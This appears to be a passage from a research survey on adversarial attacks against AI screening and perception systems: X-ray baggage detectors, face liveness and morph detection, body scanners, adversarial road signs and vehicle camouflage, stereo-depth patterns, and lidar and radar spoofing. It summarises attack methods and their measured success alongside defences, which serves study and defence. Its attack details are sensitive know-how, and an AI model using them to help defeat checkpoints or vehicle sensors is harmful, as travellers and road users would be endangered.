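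Many newer systems instead merge the two images inside one network. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with X-Adv, uses 146,997 pairs of images collected at transport hubs to show that a second view can raise accuracy considerably. The score for umbrellas, for example, rose from 33.9 to 58.6. But the system finds common items mainly in the first view and uses the second for difficult categories, so the second view does not check everything independently. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) notes that most two-view models merge the images without modelling whether they agree geometrically. Checking for that agreement could expose an attack, because a solid object has to appear at matching positions in both views.

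Research outside X-ray screening gives mixed evidence on whether using several views protects a model from attack. *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (2020) found that altering one view alone did not defeat the target model, and the attacker had to alter several together. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) tested an attack on a detector that merged images from seven cameras, and the attack succeeded even when it could alter only some of the images. Patches covering 0.1 per cent of the total view reduced the detector's accuracy score to zero. The network used information from all the other views when processing each one, so an attack on one camera could affect the rest. Merging views can therefore spread an error as well as correct it, and a scanner that keeps a separate alarm for each view avoids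 that risk. A smuggler also has less freedom than these attackers, because a single solid object determines the shadows in both X-ray views.

*Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020) notes that airports have also been moving to CT to detect more without slowing the queue. CT changes the problem more than a second view does, because an attack can no longer exploit the way the shadows of the knife and the added object blend. An attacker can still try placing objects near the knife without covering it, as X-Adv was designed to do, because a network that searches the volume still takes account of what surrounds an object.

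Some CT software instead looks for the known signatures of threat materials, as Wang and Ismail (2019) describe in *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images*. These signatures are measured from the suspicious object itself, so a neighbouring object should have little influence on them. There are therefore good reasons to expect CT and independent views to make these attacks harder, but the open literature appears to contain no test of this on either kind of baggage scanner.

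### Why so little has been published

One explanation is that few researchers are interested in attacks on detectors. New baggage-screening detectors and image collections keep appearing, but most papers compete on accuracy with ordinary bags. Secrecy can't explain the lack of follow-up on single-view detectors, because the X-Adv code and the XAD images are public, and anyone with a new detector could test it against them in an afternoon. Two of X-Adv's creators later worked on two-view scanning, and they also focused on accuracy.

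Restricted access better explains the gap in two-view and CT research. Isaac-Medina and colleagues point out that making a dataset requires having a security scanner, prohibited items and a varied supply of bags at the same time. Tao and colleagues list ten single-view datasets, nine of which are open to other researchers, and six two-view datasets, of which only two are open, both from 2024. Wang and Ismail ran part of their CT evaluation on sequestered data, so outsiders cannot repeat that part. Manufacturers and government laboratories have the machines and software, and may already know how well CT scanners resist objects like these, but they have good reason not to publish a successful attack.

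## Deceiving body scanners and face matching at checkpoints

In a checkpoint's identity check, an attacker can interfere with the camera's view of the face, the passport photograph or the comparison between the two.

### Three ways to defeat a face matcher

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a mask, a photograph or a screen instead of their own bare face. A matcher that works perfectly may still accept a good picture of an absent passport holder, because the picture resembles the passport photo. Operators therefore add presentation attack detection, or liveness detection, which looks for signs that the camera is viewing an object instead of a live face.

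A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people. If a passport office accepts one, both people can travel on the same genuine passport. Each of them shows the camera a bare face, so liveness detection does not flag them. The deception happens during the passport application, perhaps years before the trip, and the passport office is the best place to stop it. Morph detection software can help there and at the border.

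Face matching uses a neural network to convert a face into a list of numbers. An attacker can wear an adversarial pattern on the face, designed to move that list closer to another person's. Developers can train the matcher to resist such patterns, but asking travellers to uncover their faces is simpler. Liveness detection might also flag the pattern as a foreign object.

Some attackers only want to avoid recognition. This helps them little at a document check, where a failed match sends them to an officer, but it could keep a system from matching them to a watchlist.

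### Masks, photographs and screens

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. They used about 20,000 attack attempts of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. The table gives the best result any algorithm achieved against each kind of impersonation.

| Attack | Attack images | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine faces raise an alarm | Genuine faces flagged when 1% of attacks get through |
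|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with hands and frame out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

No single product achieved all these results, and only a small share of the 82 algorithms performed notably well. The perfect score on silicone masks is based on only 207 images, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent. For photographs and screens, every algorithm made more errors when the attacker's hands and the edge of the picture were out of view, apparently because the algorithms had relied partly on those clues.

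NIST described only the attacks that several developers could detect well. It withheld the rest to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. NIST's definition of a presentation attack is broad enough to cover a pattern worn on the face, but outsiders cannot tell whether the test included one.

Ngan and colleagues also found that simply adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation. Some algorithms did better with video than with a still image.

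The US Department of Homeland Security tests liveness detection products with volunteers and smartphones. Results from its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, published in March 2026, varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Twelve of the 18 systems judged images that the testers had already captured. Only one of those 12, from Paravision, met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected less than 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds on average.

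The rally tested the other six systems on the whole process of taking the picture, and three met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The system from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3 per cent of attacks, rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Identy.io's system missed none of the attacks, which included some that need specialised hardware, according to the company's own release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). However, it rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users on iPhones, above the department's limit of 5 per cent, and 3.4 per cent on Android phones.

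An earlier round of the department's tests used 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks on 21 systems. The median error rate on printouts and screens was 2 per cent, but one system's was 88 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Systems that tested the whole capture process failed 9 per cent of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. With differences this large, an airport needs test results for the exact product and camera it plans to use rather than an industry average.

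### Passport photographs that match two people

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) explains that when a face matcher compares a morph with either of the people in it, the score is usually lower than for a genuine match but higher than for two strangers. A border agency can't simply reject every score in that range, because poor lighting or ten years of ageing can also lower a genuine traveller's score. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

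Over the past seven years, leading developers have greatly reduced how often their software fails to match genuine photographs, but its vulnerability to morphs has barely changed. Ngan presented these findings at a European workshop, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (May 2026). Matchers also confuse ordinary look-alikes. In the Homeland Security rally, the median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often as random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. NIST hopes that matchers that can tell twins apart will also reject morphs.

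Until then, agencies can use separate morph detectors. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or distortions around the eyes. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine photographs. One exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 per cent of the morphs made with the university's own method. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100 per cent of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software.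 With unfamiliar software, the figure could fall well below 40 per cent. Adversarial training for baggage detectors has the same limitation.

The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72 to 90 per cent of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. They compare the identities in the two photographs, so they depend less on traces left by a particular program. In the May 2026 update, Ngan's example of a leading differential detector still caught only about 72 per cent, with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs.

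Whether that is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If one passport in 10,000 contained a morph, then among a million travellers the detector would catch 72 morphs, miss 28 and wrongly flag about 10,000 people, or roughly 140 for each morph caught. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running evaluation last updated in January 2026, now ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag only about 3,000 people but miss more morphs. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

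Preventing morphs from getting into passports avoids most of these difficulties. Ngan and Grother recommend that applicants be photographed in front of trained staff, for example at a post office, and that the staff send the pictures directly to the passport agency. Unstaffed photo booths that send pictures directly to the agency are less secure and need liveness detection so that nobody can hold up a morph on a screen. For renewals, the agency can also compare the new photograph with earlier ones and search its database for a second person who resembles it.

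These measures will take years to reach every traveller, because passports issued under older rules remain valid. In one known case, from 2018, activists got a photomontage into a passport. Ngan and Grother note that traditional border and immigration procedures uncovered the known cases, so an agency that installs detectors still needs trained examiners.

### An officer at the camera or an unattended gate

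An officer watching the camera can notice a mask, a phone screen or a strange pattern, and can ask the traveller to uncover their face. At an unattended gate, the software and sensors must detect these alone. Ngan and colleagues link the growing concern about presentation attacks to systems that take pictures without a trusted attendant. They add that some countries' border cameras have no liveness hardware and send the image to a remote server for checking. NIST's software-only results are especially relevant to those cameras. A gate operator can add depth sensors or infrared lighting, which NIST did not test.

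However, an officer is much less help against a good morph. Ngan and Grother expect a border guard to see the resemblance and let the traveller through, as the software does. If a detector has raised an alarm, an officer can take a better photograph, look for missing scars or moles and compare fingerprints with any stored in the passport. Fingerprints are harder to manipulate than a photograph the applicant supplies, because applicants usually give them in person.

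A gate's operator also has to choose a threshold. NIST's liveness report cites gates as a case where the operator may want to limit false alarms first, because fraud is rare and delays are costly. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a gate area with 10,000 genuine travellers a day would still send 100 of them to an officer.

A morph detector would add false alarms. Ngan and Grother suggest two ways to compensate. One is to make the face matcher slightly less strict, but this lets through more impostors and presumably more of the morphs that the detector misses. The other is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take all photographs under supervision. This seems better, as long as the agency has good reason to trust those countries' procedures.

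None of these tests measures how often an attack would succeed at a working checkpoint. NIST used stored images, and Homeland Security used phones. A fixed camera with good lighting may produce better images than a phone, and nearby staff may deter people from trying a mask.

### The 2014 body-scanner study

The Rapiscan Secure 1000, a scanner used in US airports from 2009 to 2013, formed an image of the traveller from X-rays that bounced back from the body. In *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (2014), Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues published the first independent security evaluation of the machine. They bought a government-surplus unit they found on eBay. In laboratory tests, they hid guns, knives and simulated explosives from the scanner by exploiting how it formed images. They also altered the operator's software so that it showed an image without contraband when the traveller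 was carrying some.

A human operator searched the images, so neither result was an adversarial attack on AI, but the way the weaknesses went unnoticed is still relevant to AI screening. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, said that the designers seemed to have assumed attackers would never get a machine to practise on. *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners* (Patringenaru, 2014) reports that Shacham wanted independent public testing to replace or supplement secret tests. The team also proposed changes to screening procedures that would reduce but not remove the blind spots. It told the manufacturer and Homeland Security about the flaws three months before publication.

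By then the X-ray scanners had left the airports for other reasons. Congress had required every airport body scanner to show a generic outline instead of an image of the traveller. In January 2013 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, announced in *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* that it would remove the X-ray machines. Its millimetre-wave scanners already had the necessary software and stayed in use. Some of the X-ray machines went to jails and courthouses, where the weaknesses still mattered.

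The change protected travellers' privacy and sped up screening, but officers can no longer check the image for objects that the software has missed, as they can at a baggage scanner. The display also gives them no reason to search for a missed object.

### The 2017 competition and newer scanners

In 2017 TSA and Homeland Security held a public competition to improve the software that searches body scans. According to IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge* (2017), they wanted fewer false alarms at the same level of security. They offered $1.5 million in prizes and hoped to attract people from outside the screening industry.

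The competition drew 11,510 entrants, who made 508 submissions in the first round and 149 in the second. Fortune and Lewis report in *Prize Competitions for R&D* that the best algorithms exceeded the organisers' optimistic expectations. Marking the right area, which tells the officer where to search, proved as difficult as detecting an object. The algorithms gave confidence scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so TSA could vary the threshold with the level of risk.

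Jeremy Walthers won the $500,000 first prize for a set of neural networks that processed images from several views, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Names Screening Algorithm Contest Winners*. The runner-up combined two-dimensional and three-dimensional data. Using several views may make a detector harder to fool, for the same reasons as in baggage screening, but the competition's stated aims were speed and accuracy, not resistance to deception.

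Daks notes in *tsa kaggle* that the rules also prohibited participants from sharing the scans publicly. The ban protects the volunteers in the images and makes it harder for a smuggler to train a substitute model for a transfer attack. It also prevents independent researchers from using the same data to test the winning methods against such attacks.

Scanner makers have since added more AI. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the QPS201, a millimetre-wave scanner that TSA approved in 2022, scans a person within milliseconds and uses AI to identify hidden objects. TSA's supplier must get the government's Transportation Security Laboratory to certify that such machines can detect contraband. In the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Photo of the Week* (2026), the laboratory also describes a kit for checking image quality after a scanner's configuration changes. Good detection requires a clear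 image, but the software may still misinterpret an unusual object even when the image is clear.

The published competition results and the laboratory's description give no error rates for objects designed to mislead a millimetre-wave scanner's software. The 2014 study can't supply them either, because its methods depended on how X-rays bounce back from the body. The laboratory could measure this weakness by giving testers full knowledge of the detection software and having them look for objects it misses. It could publish the error rates and the remedies and keep the objects secret, much as NIST did with its undisclosed presentation attacks.

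## Signs and patterns that mislead a vehicle's cameras

Anyone who can put up a poster or repaint a car can change what a vehicle's cameras record. An attack that hides a stop sign or another car may keep the vehicle from slowing down, and one that makes a nonexistent object appear may cause it to brake for no reason. An attack that makes the software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign does both, since it hides one sign and makes another appear. Signs can also mislead a vision-language model through their wording, but attacks on detectors and depth estimates rely on appearance.

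### Making one pattern work from many views

A pattern calculated for a single image usually stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by searching for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. They called the method expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses the altered pattern x′ that maximises

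Eₜ[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · Eₜ[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

- x is the object's original surface pattern.
- t is one simulated view. It turns a pattern into the image that a camera would record at a certain distance and angle, in a certain light.
- Eₜ is the average over views drawn at random from T, the range of views that the attacker expects.
- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, y*, in that view.
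- d measures how different the altered and original patterns look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference.

The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly from some views. Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but 0.01 from two side views, while another gives it 0.6 from all three. The average logarithms are about −3.1 and −0.5, so the search ranks the second pattern higher. For a hiding attack, the first term instead rewards a low score for the correct label.

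Because no computer can check every possible view, the program draws a new sample of views at each step, calculates how to change the pattern to improve the average result across them, and makes a small adjustment. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. This is one reason patterns for the road are much more conspicuous than changes to a digital image.

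"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) describes a method that simulates changes in conditions such as viewpoint and lighting to design patterns that fool an image classifier. The researchers, who had full knowledge of the model, tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle. The model labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. A printed baseball received the intended label in 59 of 100 photographs. The method can only prepare a pattern for conditions that the simulation represents reasonably well, so rain or a dirty lens may still stop the pattern from working.

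### The stop-sign stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They combined simulated views with photographs of real signs because a simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the changes to the sign's surface, since an attacker cannot control what is behind it, and made the stickers look like graffiti.

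The researchers first photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The most successful stickers worked in all 15 images, and another design worked in 10. With the better design, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was below 0.5 in four images, so a system that required more confidence might have rejected those readings. The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car and analysed every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the analysed frames, while the classifier read an unaltered sign correctly every time. The attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of frames against a second classifier.

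These were white-box attacks on classifiers that the team had built. The classifiers didn't have to find the sign, because a person cropped it out of each image by hand. When the team cropped the images more randomly, average success fell to 70 per cent on one classifier and 60 per cent on the other. No self-driving car was involved, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) later said the stickers had tricked one. The 84.8 per cent is a share of video frames, so it does not by itself mean that a car would run the sign.

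Other researchers soon questioned whether the result applied to detectors, which have to find a sign as well as read it. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the detectors they tested were not fooled. Two months later, Eykholt's team responded with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which extended the method to YOLO, a widely used detector. Together, the papers showed that an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector, but that an attacker can adapt it to do so.

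### Tests on production cars

A team at the car-technology company Harman then tested a commercial system in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019). They had no access to the car's software, so they designed altered speed limit signs to fool their own classifier and relied on the signs fooling the car's system too. They chose speed limits because most commercial systems at the time could not read other signs. They had expected fewer than 5 per cent of their signs to work on the car, but report that such signs consistently fooled its sign recognition in drive-by tests. The tests did not measure how the car drove in response.

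In March 2019, the Chinese security team Tencent Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. In a staged test, the team placed small stickers on a road surface, and a real Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system moved into the wrong lane, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. The researchers also found a way to take over the steering remotely through an ordinary computer intrusion.

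Tesla said it had already fixed the main software flaw in updates issued in 2017 and 2018. It called the lane test "not a realistic concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should always be ready to. CyberScoop noted that Tesla drivers had not always stayed alert. Tesla's argument also depends on having a driver, so it does not apply to driverless robotaxis.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company McAfee's tests of altered speed limit signs on 2016 Teslas. The researchers first used stickers designed using their own classifier, but found that a much simpler alteration also worked. The cars' camera, made by Mobileye, read a 35 mph limit as 85. In one test, the cruise control then began to accelerate the car, and the researchers braked well before it reached 85.

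The car accelerated only if the driver had just switched on cruise control in a particular way. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use such an attack before cars became truly autonomous. Mobileye argued that the altered sign would also fool a person. Even if that is true, a person would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street, and a car could check the sign against a map of speed limits. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that autonomous vehicles would use mapping data as well as cameras.

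McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019, but neither announced plans to fix the existing hardware. McAfee could not fool a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle, though the researchers said their testing was very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras by then, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. Older Teslas remained vulnerable because their owners could not upgrade to the new hardware.

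Simulation lets researchers study dangerous outcomes without putting anyone at risk. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the roads of CARLA, a driving simulator. They attacked two early end-to-end models, one trained on human driving and the other trained by trial and error. They added up the steering angle over all the frames in which the lines were visible, instead of counting wrong labels, and searched for lines that pushed this total as far as possible to one side.

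Some patterns made the simulated car leave its lane or crash. The car was by far the most vulnerable when turning right and fairly resistant when driving straight. An analysis suggested that one network steered left when it should have turned right partly because it confused the lines with a barrier that appeared often in left turns during training. The models used one camera and no other sensor, so they may be easier to mislead than a current robotaxi.

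### Fake signs from image generators

More recent appearing attacks use models that generate images from written descriptions. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adjusts the generator until a sign detector reports a chosen sign. A second model keeps the image close to a description that leaves out features people would recognise, such as the word "STOP", so the result looks more like graffiti or a logo than a road sign.

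This exploits a difference between people and detectors. When Ma and colleagues generated stop signs without the word "STOP", only 19 per cent of human answers identified them as stop signs, but the detector identified 82 per cent of the images as stop signs. People relied mainly on the word, while the detector responded more to shape and colour.

The team tested the attack in several settings and counted something different as success in each.

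| Setting | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital: pictures pasted into photographs and tested on eight detectors | The detector reports a stop sign | 82.7% of cases on average |
| Real scene: printed pictures filmed outdoors | The detector reports the chosen sign in a video frame | 83.3% of frames |
| Real vehicles: two production models driven past the pictures | The sign appears on the car's display | 97% of runs |
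| Simulated drive | The car stops for the false stop sign | 10 of 10 runs |

The outdoor average combines very different results for different signs. The false speed limit worked in at least 96 per cent of frames by day and night, but the false stop sign worked in 85 per cent in sunshine and 48 per cent at night. The results on production cars are the best evidence that the attack can transfer to software the attacker has never seen. Those tests covered a speed limit and a "children crossing" sign, and an observer only watched the display, so they do not show that a real car would brake. The simulation measured braking, but with research software instead of a manufacturer's system.

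Older attacks never made the simulated car stop. Ma and colleagues attribute this to range, since the detector detected older patterns only when the car was close, but detected theirs from much farther away. The older pixel-based method also worked poorly on detectors it wasn't designed for. It succeeded in 98.6 per cent of digital cases on its intended detector, but in no more than about 20 per cent on any of the other seven.

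In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the new pictures showed a real sign. Only 41 per cent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so it might still attract attention. Software that finds and removes suspicious patches offered little practical help. The most effective version cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of genuine signs.

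### Road art that looks solid from one position

An artist can stretch a picture on the ground so that it looks three-dimensional from one position. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used this technique to make detectors report a car where there was only a flat picture on the road. They say that people would see ordinary road markings, but they report no test of this. A driver looking from nearly the same position as the camera might see the illusion too.

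All the driving tests took place in the CARLA simulator. The researchers designed the pictures using one detector and tested them on four others. For each metre of distance, they measured the share of frames in which the detector confidently reported the false object. This share exceeded 90 per cent in good conditions and was mostly between 60 and 80 per cent in poor light or rain. The least affected detector reported the object reliably only at very short range.

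The illusion works only over roughly the last 6 to 10 metres. Shuvo and Hossain argue that this short range makes it more dangerous, because the car has no time for a safe manoeuvre and may brake hard in front of other traffic. They calculate that a car at 30 to 40 mph has 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. But the short range also limits the attack. At 20 frames a second, the tracker gets only 8 to 12 images to confirm the object, and the car passes over the picture before it can slow down much. The frame counts do not show whether the car would brake at all.

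In a second simulation, vehicles warned each other by radio. The simulation assumed that a deceived car brakes and sends emergency messages, which then crowd the network. The worst-case age of the latest safety information rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles, and to 321 milliseconds with 120. The larger increase is 89 per cent, but that is only about 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels two metres. Because the simulation assumed the deception had succeeded, it adds no evidence that the deception would work.

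### Camouflage against several cameras

Bill Swearingen's wrapped Toyota had to mislead only a roadside camera. A vehicle with several cameras may capture another car in more than one of them and merge the images into a bird's-eye map of its surroundings, which detectors use to locate cars in three dimensions. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage to hide a car by attacking this map. Because different detectors depend on similar maps, the researchers expected the attack to transfer between detectors better than one aimed at a particular detector's scores.

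They compared the map of a scene containing the camouflaged car with the map of the same scene without the car. The program changes the camouflage to minimise

mean of |B_camouflaged − B_empty| over the region M

Here each B holds the numbers that make up a map, and M is the area around the car. If the difference reached zero, the software would have no information in that area to tell the car from an empty road. The search had to be restricted to M because the car affects only about 3 per cent of the map. When the researchers tried to match the whole map, changes elsewhere obscured the useful signal and the attack had almost no effect.

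In simulation, the camouflage reduced the target detector's average precision for the car from 0.618 to 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four related detectors that the attack was not designed for also performed worse. One detector's score fell from 0.721 to 0.285, while the least affected detector's score fell from 0.514 to 0.381. The effect varied with the car's distance and direction. Across 24 combinations of the two, the target detector's average precision ranged from 0.001, where it almost never found the car, to 0.641, about the same as its average for a normally painted car. A moving vehicle would pass through several such positions, giving the software more chances to detect the car.

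For a physical test, the team covered a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage and used a six-camera rig to collect 150 samples of it and 150 of the normally painted car. The camouflage succeeded when the software missed the camouflaged car in a case where it had detected the normally painted one. The success rate was 49.6 per cent on the detector used to design the camouflage and averaged 51.2 per cent on three others, two of them of a different design. An earlier camouflage, made for single cameras, achieved between 29 and 43 per cent. The test used recorded images, and no automated vehicle had to follow or avoid the Audi.

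The camouflage is designed for one vehicle's shape, so an attacker would have to repeat the calculation for a different kind of car. Simple image processing did not remove the threat, and compressing the camera images made the simulated attack slightly stronger. Retraining on 500 camouflaged examples brought the main detector back to 0.615, almost its original score, but another detector that originally scored 0.721 recovered only to 0.479. The training examples and the test used the same camouflage, so the result has the same limitation as adversarial training against X-Adv.

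### Patterns that distort depth

Some vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for nearby objects. The distance is

Z = F·B / s

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. To measure s, the software has to find the same point in both images. That is difficult when a pattern repeats, because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose that F is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. An object 30 metres away produces a shift of 10 pixels. If the software matches the wrong stripe and measures 15 pixels instead, it places the object at 20 metres.

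A team led by Sara Rampazzi found that visual patterns can cause distance errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving scenario, the researchers projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Other patterns can make an obstacle seem farther away, which could be more dangerous because the approaching vehicle might brake too late.

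The team ran simulations and did tests with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The university's announcement gives no success rates or range of distances, so it shows that the error can occur but not how reliably an attacker could cause it. The team was due to present the full study at a computer security conference in November 2026.

Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same mistake without an attacker. Rampazzi's team therefore tried to correct the matching step instead of adding more examples of such patterns to the training data. They changed conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns.

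## False sensor signals and the protection that several sensors give

Posters and stickers change what a camera photographs. Lidar, radar and satellite receivers measure the timing or frequency of signals, so an attacker can mislead them by transmitting signals. In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends false signals that the sensor processes as real, producing a false reading that may look normal. In jamming, the attacker drowns out the real signals with stronger ones, which usually causes an obvious gap or noise in the sensor's output.

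### Creating and erasing objects

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. As *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, a false pulse reaches the sensor through the same physical channel as a real echo, so the sensor accepts it. If a false pulse arrives 0.2 microseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar may record a point 30 metres away. A cluster of such points in the shape of a car can make the software report a car on an empty road.

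Researchers have gradually learned to control more false LiDAR points. The first attack could only place them farther away than the attacker's device, according to *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021). The next placed up to 10 points closer than the device, and later attacks placed 100 and then 200. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a more recent attack, PLA-LiDAR, that injects thousands.

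An attacker can erase an object from a lidar's view by flooding the receiver with rapid pulses. Researchers often call this spoofing, although it works by jamming. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes how the real echo disappears among the pulses, so the lidar loses that point. If this happens to the points on a pedestrian, the software may miss the person.

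An attacker can mislead radar by faking the gap between the outgoing and returning frequencies, which the radar uses to measure distance. If the outgoing frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 60 metres away shows a gap of 8 megahertz and one from 30 metres shows 4. A false signal that copies the rising frequency with a different delay therefore makes an object appear at a different distance, and a small additional frequency shift makes it appear to move. Khan and colleagues report that such attacks can create phantom obstacles, hide real vehicles or make a vehicle seem to brake. They found far less research on radar than on cameras and lidar.

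### What newer lidars changed

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses. An attacker who can predict when the lidar will fire can time a false pulse to appear at a chosen distance. If the lidar shifts each firing time at random by up to 0.2 microseconds, the false points scatter over 30 metres instead of forming the shape of a car. Some lidars also give their pulses a signature, such as a particular interval between two pulses, and ignore returns that lack it.

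*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that manufacturers first added these functions to stop lidars from interfering with one another. The functions make it harder to place a convincing false object, but they are much less useful against flooding, which does not require the attacker to predict the timing. The paper also cites earlier research in which none of these functions prevented serious failures such as missing a pedestrian.

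Researchers are now trying to make signatures less predictable and to recover lost echoes. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* uses new random parameters for every shot, so an attacker who knows how the defence works still cannot predict the next signature. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* uses a neural network to rebuild the scene from the whole received signal, not just its peaks.

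Randomised timing and signatures cannot expose a mirror, because the misleading return is the lidar's own pulse. A mirror can make a reflected object appear in empty space, or deflect the beam so that the lidar misses a real obstacle. Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both effects on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026). The software labelled one reflection a vehicle with 74 per cent confidence, and false obstacles triggered emergency braking. This is stronger evidence than a detector's score alone, because the researchers also tracked how the error affected planning and control.

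*MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that removes these phantoms. Its threat model includes an attacker who knows the complete design and every parameter value, and positions the mirror to evade the defence. This is a much harder test than replaying the attack the defence was built to stop.

Few researchers have tested false signals on moving vehicles. In one PLA-LiDAR experiment, both the attacker's vehicle and the target were moving, which addresses the objection that such attacks work only on parked cars. *Navigating Threats* presents the experiment as a test of feasibility, so the result does not show how often the attack would work in traffic.

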